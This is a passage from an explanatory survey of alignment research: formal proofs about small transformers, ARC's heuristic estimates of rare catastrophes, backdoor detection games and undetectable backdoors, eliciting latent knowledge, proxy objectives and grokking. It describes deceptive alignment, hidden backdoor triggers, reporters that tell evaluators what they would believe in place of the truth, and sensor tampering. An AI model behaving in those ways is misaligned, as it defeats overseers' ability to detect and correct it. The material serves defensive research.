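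The verifiers can be wrong. Under the strict scoring rules, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Some counterexamples violated the property on one type of hardware but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. The organisers hope eventually to require any tool that claims a property holds to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

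### Shorter proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

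The simplest proof is to run a network on every input. This gives its exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by first working out how the networks find the maximum.

Each network has a single attention head, a component that gives every number in the list a weight and passes on a weighted mixture. The researchers reverse-engineered one network and confirmed with measurements that the others work the same way. The weight grows exponentially with the number, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. The head copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest one dominates the output. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the head have little effect on the output.

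Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that computes a number from the weights of a network M. The second is a mathematical argument that

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ with this architecture}$$

Running C on a particular network gives an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The argument holds for every network of this type, so misinterpreting one network can weaken its guarantee but cannot make it false. Almost all of the proof's length comes from the computation, so Gross and colleagues measured length by the number of operations in C.

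The first shortcut uses the fact that the head outputs a mixture. Gross and colleagues proved that a network is right on an input if it is right on all simpler inputs that have the same largest number and the same last number, and that use at most one other number from the original. For the input 10, 25, 40, 12, these simpler inputs include 10, 10, 40, 12 and 25, 25, 40, 12. They therefore only had to check combinations of three numbers, at most 64³ = 262,144, and assume the worst about their order. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, some 4 million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

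Even shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers by splitting the network's computation into parts and assuming the worst about each part separately. This can make the proven bound much looser. For example, suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a quantity y. When y is 0, the first part is 10 and the second lies between −1 and 1. When y is 1, the first part is 0 and the second lies between 9 and 11. The sum is never below 9, but adding the parts' separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1, because it uses y = 1 for the first part and y = 0 for the second.

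Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of the second part, for each value of y, into the first. In the example, the first part then becomes 10 in both cases, the remainder in the second is between −1 and 1, and the bound rises to 9. On the real networks, this change doubled the accuracy that one of the short proofs guaranteed.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
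|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Shorter proof, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Shorter proof, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Shorter proof, with the cheapest treatment of attention weights | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column gives the number of free parameters that would still be needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Proofs that leave fewer free parameters tend to be shorter, which suggests that better understanding of a network is associated with shorter proofs about it. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the shorter proofs, and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees.

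The approach worked well on longer lists. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The proof that uses combinations of three numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to shortening the proofs further was the accumulation of small, unexplained errors. A product of four matrices largely determines the attention weights, and this product is close to a simple pattern about 620 times as strong as the next-largest component. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy guarantee worthless.

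For example, 100 independent errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10 in one direction or the other, but a bound proved without knowing the signs must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. They studied networks with one layer, and the problem is likely to be worse in networks with many.

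A guarantee of average accuracy also gives little protection against rare misbehaviour. With 16.8 million possible inputs, a bound of 95.3% leaves almost 800,000 on which the network could do anything. If somebody had planted a wrong answer on one input, only the brute-force proof would have been tight enough to reveal it.

Researchers have since used compact proofs to evaluate explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the tightness of a bound as a measure of an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof as a measure of its simplicity. This would help an auditor, because a plausible interpretation that describes the wrong computation should give a poor bound. Gross and colleagues found evidence of this in their own networks. For proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher when a network's attention was closer to the simple pattern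 that the proof assumed.

They had planned to move on to one-layer transformers with an additional ReLU layer, trained on modular addition. To deal with the accumulating errors, they suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on such estimates for several years, and describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. ARC's heuristic arguments, like proofs, derive a conclusion about a network's outputs from the network's structure, but they may assume that two quantities are independent if nobody has found a connection between them. The conclusion is therefore an estimate, which can be overturned if somebody later finds a connection.

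4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of an ARC post, gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. All three occur together once in 10¹⁸ inputs, so estimating that probability by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who understands that the conditions are independent can estimate each one from about 3 million inputs and multiply the results. If two of the conditions always occur together, the probability is one in 10¹², a million times higher. A model with hidden behaviour might contain such a connection.

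ARC first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small language models. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the models' internals did better than naive sampling. But 4o4 AI's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that the method inspired by heuristic arguments did not do better than red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that produce the rare output. ARC then turned to simpler networks, hoping to establish what it calls the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that works from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

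Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for one class of networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. The researchers gave these networks random weights and estimated each network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it.

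The method describes the inputs as a probability distribution and works out how each layer changes that distribution. The simplest version mainly tracks the average value of each unit. The next adds the covariances, which measure how units vary together, and higher-order versions also track how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of these quantities takes more computation, but in wide networks it makes the estimate more accurate.

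For networks of width n and a fixed number of layers, and for a small enough target error ε, the comparison with sampling is

$$\text{time for sampling} \propto \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{time for the new method} \propto \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The advantage therefore grows in proportion to the width. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks whose activation functions (the operations that units apply to their inputs) are polynomials, and tested the method on ReLU networks. At a width of 256 and with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less error than sampling that used the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less error. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

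The results for rare events are more directly relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that the task was to estimate the probability of an unusually large value. Sampling 5,695 random inputs becomes worse than guessing zero once that probability falls below 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, the new method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, and it continued to beat all the alternatives they tested until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million.

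In principle, such an estimate could serve as the penalty C in internals-based selection. Ordinary training may never encounter a dangerous event that occurs once in a million inputs, in which case it cannot teach the model to avoid it. If developers could estimate the event's probability from the weights, they could train the model to make the event less likely without seeing it happen. They would also not need the adversary in Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, which has to describe the dangerous inputs.

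Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another network with random weights. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They think this may be because their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and training makes a network less random. To handle trained networks, they suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random remainder. They expect that finding the structured part will require access to the training history. Their method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for board games but not for conversations with users.

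The explanation also has to be found, and *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses the hope that gradient descent could search for explanations much as it searches for models. The explanation of a language model might have to take many facts for granted, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and the search would have to learn which ones. This search would itself be a form of training, so it raises the regress from 2019 again, but in a milder form because researchers could compare an explanation's estimates with sampling wherever sampling works.

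ARC is continuing in this direction and has set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve its methods for random MLPs. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the attempt to detect and address misalignment through explanations of networks "an ambitious bet".

### Backdoors and a game of detection

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, where the trigger corresponds to a sign that training is over.

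They define a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function f that answers yes or no to every input. A trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker builds a second function f* that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to work out which. The defender can read the function's full description and only has to recognise the trigger, not find it, as a monitor would during deployment.

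If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here d is the VC dimension of the attacker's class of functions, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, dε is 0.001, so the defender rarely loses. If the backdoor can affect one input in a thousand, the defender may do little better than guess.

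The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender takes a small random sample of the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the given input. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Because the backdoor affects few inputs, most samples miss it, and the vote usually matches f's answer. If the suspect function's answer differs from the vote, the defender reports a backdoor.

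This exact procedure takes far too long for large problems. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists whenever there is a fast algorithm for learning the class of functions. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing against the class of all logic circuits of reasonable size, because that class is broad enough for an attacker to scramble a function's workings. An inspector who has no suspicious input to examine faces a harder task. Goldwasser, Kim and two co-authors had already proved in 2022, also under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant behaviour that no efficient inspector can detect, even one who can read all the weights.

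Removing a backdoor may be easier than detecting it. Christiano and colleagues cite 2024 work led by Goldwasser on correcting the answers of a possibly backdoored model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. Its efficient methods cover fairly simple functions, such as those that are almost linear.

### Reading the mechanism

Some functions allow a much faster defence that looks at how the function reached its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes or no questions about the input, and each sequence of answers ends at a leaf that gives the output. If every input is equally likely, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of random inputs reach leaves 20 or more questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to be at a deep leaf, so the defender only needs to count the questions the tree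 asked about the given input. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

Doing the same with other functions is harder. Christiano and colleagues give an example of two formulas made of simple logic gates that disagree on only one of their 2ⁿ possible inputs. A defender can't recognise this trigger by looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of signals, because every gate in the backdoored formula receives every combination at least an eighth of the time when the inputs are random. The defender can see something unusual only after rewriting the formula in an equivalent form, which contains a piece that is active for one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹.

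Something similar could defeat tools that examine a network's units or directions one at a time. The activation of each unit or direction could look ordinary on the trigger input, even though the combination of activations was extremely rare. How often this occurs in trained networks is an empirical question, and later sections cover experiments on the limits of current tools.

### Whether the worst case matters for ordinary training

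The impossibility results show that some functions defeat every efficient inspector, but not that training is likely to produce such functions. Similarly, verification is hard in the worst case, but tools still settled thousands of problems in the 2025 competition. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction. Gradient descent works through small improvements, and a half-built version of the construction would probably not improve a model's score.

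They consider it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense. Its workings could be too tangled for people to follow, even though nobody scrambled them deliberately. No theorem establishes how hard such a network is to inspect.

Developers also know more than the defender in the game. They have the training data and can save the model at every stage, so they may be able to see when a suspicious mechanism appeared. In the cryptographic construction, the attacker uses a secret to build the function, and a defender who had that secret could easily recognise the trigger. The impossibility result for circuits depends on withholding the secret from the defender. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game in which the defender learns how the function was produced.

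The encouraging results don't transfer straightforwardly to deceptive alignment either. In the game, the attacker must be able to insert a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, but in deceptive alignment the trigger would arise from the network's architecture and training data, and it might be a feature many models would learn to use. Relearning the function and taking a vote could then fail, because the new functions might learn the same deception. Christiano and colleagues therefore prefer defences that look for the mechanism a model uses to detect that it is in training, although they have few examples.

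The relevance of the worst case also depends on how developers use the inspector. Ordinary training does not specifically favour networks that the inspector would misread. If developers use the inspector's verdict as a penalty, training does favour such networks, and may produce something closer to what an adversary would build. Training is still limited to networks it can reach through a series of small improvements, a much narrower range than an adversary has. If a person has tampered with the weights, the theorems apply directly because that person is a real adversary.

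The impossibility proofs show that, if their cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method is guaranteed to find hidden behaviour in every possible network. A guarantee therefore has to rest on an assumption about where the network came from, for example that a known training run produced it.

### The missing specification

A proof also needs a statement to prove. Gross and colleagues say their method could bound any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification". Accuracy at finding the largest of four numbers has such a specification. The competition's problems include other formally specified properties, such as a network predicting a larger value when a certain input increases, or advising an aircraft correctly across a range of positions and speeds.

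Even modest goals can be hard to express in this form. One group of problems in the competition concerns chatbots that should admit to being machines when users ask. The designers wanted a classifier to recognise the question in any wording. That goal has no mathematical definition, so they generated rewordings of each sentence, converted each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A tool can prove that the classifier is right everywhere in the box, but the box may leave out a wording that nobody generated, and it probably includes many points that correspond to no sentence.

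There is no accepted formal statement of "this model pursues no proxy". A behavioural version might require the model to do well on the base objective in every situation it could meet. To prove this, one would have to describe all those situations mathematically and define the base objective in each. For the maze agent, this would mean a formula that separates doors from everything else in any possible image. An agent that pursued doors but sometimes got lost would also fail, so the condition would measure competence as well as objectives.

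A version about internals would have to identify which parts of a network make up its search and establish what those parts represent. Identifying the search would require a formal specification of optimization, which nobody had in 2019. Establishing what its parts represent is no easier. Suppose an auditor proves that the agent in the room with the lamp always chooses the plan with the highest value in some direction of its activations. The proof wouldn't establish whether that direction represents light or button presses, because the two always occur together in the training room and the weights have no labels that refer to the outside world.

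The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is acceptably low. Developers would need a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good the model's outputs are, or perhaps how good states of the world are, but they would not need to define a proxy. The function could be impractically slow to compute, as long as it was precisely defined. If it missed some kinds of harm, training could produce a model that caused those harms while its estimated risk stayed low.

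The plan can also include a tool that checks whether outputs look good "for the right reasons" by detecting when an unusual mechanism produced them. This could catch a model that behaved honestly on trusted examples and then started to tamper with its sensors. It would probably not catch the agent that maximises button presses, because that agent has been pressing the button for the same reason all along.

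## Regularisation: what theory predicts and small networks show

Developers can penalise a network for being large or slow without defining what a proxy is. Size and speed are possible choices of C in the selection formula. Penalising them requires no examples of what to avoid, whereas penalising a named concept such as deception does. The hope is that networks with proxy objectives differ from other networks in general properties like these. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues predicted the effects of two penalties, one on an algorithm's description length and one on its running time, and saw drawbacks in both.

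### Short algorithms and fast algorithms

An algorithm's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down. No general method can find the shortest description of a trained network, but developers can favour short ones by penalising large weights, reusing the same weights in several places, or allowing each unit only a few connections. Hubinger and colleagues expected this pressure to make mesa-optimizers more likely, because a search procedure can be shorter than a long list of the answers it would find.

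Their example is an algorithm that has to get through one long maze. Suppose the route passes 5,000 junctions with two exits each, so a list of the correct turns takes 5,000 bits. If a program that solves any maze takes 2,000 bits (an invented figure), a penalty on description length favours the program, even though training contains only one maze. That program would be a mesa-optimizer. A penalty on running time favours the list, because looking up a turn is faster than exploring dead ends.

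Search also becomes more useful as tasks become more varied. In a simple model from the same paper, training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Training can spend them on tuning the network for each of N different situations, or on building a search procedure that costs f(x) bits to build and then contributes x bits in every situation. The best amount of search is

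$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, so nearly all the effort goes into tuning. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and each situation gets a total of 125 bits, compared with 100 without search. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model rests on many questionable simplifications.

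A time penalty has the opposite effect, because it favours doing the work once, during training, and storing the results as fast heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest logic circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, though they call this speculative. But if an optimizer arises anyway, the penalty can favour one that pursues a proxy, even if it scores worse on the base objective, because a good proxy saves computation.

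A preference for short descriptions can also favour proxies, because there are far more proxy objectives than base objectives and some proxy is likely to be shorter than the base objective. The paper's example is evolution. An innate desire for food can have a short description because it refers to tastes and smells that the senses already supply, whereas a desire to spread one's genes would need a built-in model of DNA, which early humans could not have inferred from what they saw.

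### Whether enough data makes simplicity safe

In the online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that selecting for short algorithms and selecting for fast ones should have different effects as the training data grow. Selecting the shortest algorithm should eventually produce an optimizer that pursues the base objective, once the data cover everything the developers care about, whereas selecting the fastest may produce a table of stored answers that acts at random on anything new.

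Some invented numbers for the maze agent show how this could work. Suppose "reach red things" takes 10 bits to describe and "reach doors" takes 30. While every door is red, the proxy is shorter. Each kind of maze that breaks the colour rule adds a 5-bit exception to the proxy. After five exceptions the proxy takes 35 bits, so a length penalty favours "reach doors".

Hubinger replied that the base objective would have to be the shortest objective that fits all the training data, which he thought would very rarely happen. In the example, "reach things with handles" might take 20 bits and fit every maze without a cupboard. He accepted that training might come fairly close to the base objective without matching it.

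The reader also pointed out that people have complicated desires, such as a wish for status, so evolution did not simply select the shortest proxies. Hubinger agreed that the extra complexity was worth it for status, but saw no reason to expect extra complexity to bring an objective closer to the base objective. He broadly agreed that length penalties help against pseudo-alignment and time penalties make it worse, with many exceptions.

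The main question is therefore how much data would be enough. If the base objective takes 30 bits to describe, there are about a billion shorter descriptions, and the training data must rule out every one that names a different objective. Each extra bit in the base objective doubles that number. One varied maze may rule out many proxies at once, so the number of mazes need not grow as fast. But on the model above, more varied data would also make the network more likely to be an optimizer.

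### A translator and a simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) tried to design a penalty for a closely related problem, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer.

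Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor's internal state represents about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two disagree if a robber takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. What a person would believe is a proxy for the truth, just as button presses are a proxy for light in the room with the lamp.

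Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the environment as a set of causally linked variables, some of which the developers cannot observe, and define an honest answer as the value the agent considers most probable. Suppose the evaluator who gives feedback is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. Then a training method that does not distinguish between agents that behave equally well in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem does not give a probability for this outcome.

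A second theorem covers training in which evaluators make mistakes that a model can learn to predict. If an engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, an agent that calls such code correct scores better than an honest one. Every agent with the best possible training score is then dishonest. To favour honesty, a penalty has to outweigh the score an agent loses by being honest.

The first theorem does not cover penalties on the reporter's internals, because these penalties score the two reporters differently. Christiano and colleagues tried several and, for each, looked for a conceivable case in which it would select the human simulator. They assumed that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables with probabilities attached to the links between them.

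Their first penalty is on complexity, but for a large enough predictor the simulator is the simpler reporter. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, and that model stays the same size as the predictor grows. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the dictionary has to build up from atoms to molecules to solid objects before the translator can answer a question about a diamond.

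Penalising computation time seems more likely to favour the translator, because it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for every question. The penalty fails if that reasoning is easy in all the training cases, because the simulator's computation time is then fixed while the translator's still grows. Christiano and colleagues considered this penalty more promising than the previous one, but left open whether a dataset with hard enough questions could make it work.

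They also considered penalising reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the theft of the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so a translator can answer earlier. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is still uncertain. A reporter penalised for answering late would say that it is safe.

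Another penalty targets reporters that would work with many predictors. A translator depends on the details of one predictor, but a simulator only needs the predicted video. A simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. This adds little to the simulator if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of physics might, since the same few laws apply to every atom.

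Finally, people could compare answers across many inputs and penalise suspicious patterns. A simulator would report tampering where a person could see it, but deny it in an almost identical case where a person could not. However, a more elaborate simulator could give answers that look consistent, and the effort this takes might not grow with the size of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample is far from conclusive.

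In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that the Center received 197 proposals and awarded 56 of them a total of $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. The main families of proposals had counterexamples too.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary more | The simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | The simulator picks at random among the stories that fit the video |
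| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | True answers carry useful information | The reporter uses answers that nobody can check as a code |
| Penalise reporters that help to predict people's beliefs | The simulator contains a model of a person | A scrambled simulator is no use for any other task |
| Require similar answers for similar activations | The simulator's answer flips once tampering becomes just too fast for the camera | In the predictor's activations, a small change, like adding the word "not", may mean a large change in the world |
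| Penalise reading many activations | The translator can skip the predicted video | Fewer activations may settle what a person will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state first | Compression could remove what the simulator needs | The best compression may itself work by simulating a person |

None of this comes from trained networks. Christiano and colleagues count any counterexample against a penalty, however unlikely the case, so a penalty that fails their test might still select the translator most of the time.

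### Two circuits in one small network

Experiments can show what a penalty does in practice, at least where researchers know which algorithms a network might learn. The best-studied case is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible sums. A small transformer trained on some of them soon gets all the training sums right and nearly all the others wrong. After much more training, it starts to get the others right too. Power and others discovered this delayed success, called grokking, in 2021. Neel Nanda and others later found that the successful networks use trigonometry, in effect turning each number into an angle and adding the angles.

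The training score alone does not explain the change, since it was already almost perfect. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it by weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. The networks minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{(x,\,y^*)} \log \frac{e^{o_{y^*}(x)}}{\sum_{y} e^{o_{y}(x)}} \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

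where D is the number of training examples, y* is the right answer to x, and the logit o_y(x) is the score that the network gives to answer y. The norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term keeps falling as the network gives right answers higher logits, even when it already gets everything right. Higher logits usually take larger weights, which raise the second term.

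In this account, two circuits can produce the right answers in training, one that memorises the examples and one that uses the general rule. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. Memorising each additional example requires a larger weight norm, so the memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The general circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency stays the same.

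In an example with invented numbers, either circuit used alone gives right answers a logit of 10 and wrong ones a logit of 0, so the first term is about 0.005. α is 0.0001.

| Training examples | Norm, memorising | Norm, general rule | Total loss, memorising | Total loss, general rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 20 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

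Memorising gives a lower loss than the rule below 1,000 examples and a higher loss above 1,000. Varma and colleagues call this crossing point the critical dataset size. Increasing α multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so the crossing point doesn't move. In grokking, generalisation is delayed because the network learns the memorising circuit faster than the general one. Once the general circuit appears, training can lower the loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit.

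Varma and colleagues first checked this logic in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, each with an adjustable strength. Grokking occurred when the general table was more efficient than the other but slower to learn. Performance on new examples never improved when they made the general table less efficient, and it improved immediately when they made both tables equally fast to learn.

They then tested the predictions on real networks. They trained networks on random labels, which no rule fits, to measure memorising alone. To measure the general rule alone, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric part. As the training set grew, memorising needed more weight norm to produce the same logits, but the general rule did not. But the results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising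 networks were more efficient than some of the networks that learned the general rule.

The theory also predicted that a network could lose the general rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they got every one right, then continued training on a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell sharply to nearly zero. This size was the same for every strength of weight decay, as predicted. This is especially useful evidence because the networks had already learned the rule, so a failure to find it cannot explain why they ended up memorising.

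The theory also allows a network trained on a set near the critical size to end up with a mixture of both circuits, though it does not strictly require this. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on sets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six settled at middling accuracy on new sums long after they had learned the training set.

### Revisions since 2023

Researchers had already seen grokking without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues called this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggested that gradient descent may itself tend to favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this tendency.

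*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports more such cases in modular arithmetic, including networks whose weight norm rose throughout training. It concludes that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential to grokking. These results rule out explanations that require the total norm to fall, but they are weaker evidence against explanations based on efficiency, because a network can use its weights more efficiently even as its norm grows, if its logits grow even more.

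*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found another reason weight decay can matter. Without it, grokking sometimes starts and then stops abruptly because of rounding. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e⁻¹⁷ rounds to exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit is far enough above the others, the computed error on that example is zero, and the example no longer changes the weights. Some of the benefit of weight decay may therefore come from keeping logits in a range the computer can handle, rather than from a preference for general rules.

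Other work agrees that weight decay affects the speed of grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs that grokked and found

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto \lambda^{-0.64}$$

where T is the training time before the network generalises and λ is the strength of weight decay. Other things being equal, ten times as much weight decay would make grokking about 4.4 times as fast. Larger networks did not generalise sooner. The effect also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), more weight decay tended to speed up grokking with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, but the trend was not evident with a third, Adam.

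Attempts to predict exactly when grokking occurs have been less successful. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how long networks take to memorise and to generalise, and used the point where the two times cross to predict when grokking sets in. When weight decay varied, only 19 of 42 combinations of task and setting gave a usable comparison. The predicted values did not match the observed ones, and adding them did not detectably improve a model that already used the task and the weight decay.

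There is also no agreed theory of grokking. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) still gives weight decay the central role, but claims that it works by making the network treat neighbouring inputs uniformly. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) lists competition between circuits as one of several explanations. Another is that the network switches from barely changing its internal features to learning new ones. The later work does not overturn Varma and colleagues' main comparison for networks trained with weight decay, but weight decay is neither necessary for grokking nor the whole cause of it.

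### Memorising is not the same as pursuing a proxy

The clock-face experiments test whether a penalty favours a rule over a memorised list. In the maze with red doors, both "reach doors" and its proxy, "reach red things", are rules. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as examples are added because each one takes extra weight, but an agent that aims for red things needs no extra weight for another maze with a red door. If a network can recognise red with less weight than it needs to recognise a door, the efficiency argument predicts that weight decay will favour the proxy, however many such mazes the developers add.

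Mazes with blue doors would change this, since an agent that aims for red would then need exceptions. When the data contradict a shortcut often enough, the shortcut becomes more complex than the real rule, and a penalty on weights speeds up the switch to the real rule or makes it possible. This combines the reader's objection from 2019 with the results on grokking. The penalty supplements such data but does not replace them. For questions that people cannot answer, such as whether an undetectable robber has taken the diamond, there may be no data that contradict the human simulator.

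The experiments also benefited from a task with one correct rule for all 12,769 sums, and no other compact rule that fitted the training data but failed elsewhere. In these networks, "simpler" has therefore meant "not memorised". Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, and add that weight norm is only one of the constraints on training. However, they point to language models that keep using a general method of copying patterns from their input when trained with weight decay, but lose it when trained without. They hypothesise that efficiency explains this too.

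### Sparsity and readable networks

Developers can also use a penalty to make a network easier to inspect, whatever its objective is. In November 2025, OpenAI described weight-sparse transformers, which are language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. The company says that how these models do simple tasks is easier to trace than in ordinary models, but that sparser models are less capable at a given size.

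That loss of capability matters more here than with ordinary weight decay, which developers often use because it improves performance. A company that wants the most capable model has a reason to keep the penalty small. It could train a larger sparse model to recover the lost capability, but that would cost more.

Sparsity does not favour doors over red things either, and the penalty could even favour the proxy, because a detector for red may need very few connections. Hubinger and colleagues list sparse connections among the constraints that push training towards simple algorithms. If their hypothesis is right, this would also make compact search procedures more likely. But if a sparse network aims for red things, an auditor may have a better chance of finding the few connections through which colour affects its choice of route. This helps only if someone inspects the network and then rejects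 or retrains it.

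## Experiments with networks trained to read other networks

Someone who inspects a sparse network still has to trace its connections by hand. Researchers have also trained networks to inspect other networks. These readers take another network's weights or activations as input and output a label, such as "backdoored", or a description in words. They are the closest thing so far to the meta-learner that Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019, which would have trained models as well as inspected them.

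Researchers first make many models M₁, …, Mₙ, each with a known property bᵢ, which they have usually planted. They then adjust the reader R to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(R(M_i),\, b_i\big)$$

where ℓ measures how far the reader's output is from the truth. Finally, they test the reader on models it did not see in training. Success means little if the new models differ only in detail, for example in having a backdoor with another trigger. A selector would also have to recognise kinds of property that nobody planted, because developers can't list in advance every proxy a network might pursue.

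### Backdoor detectors

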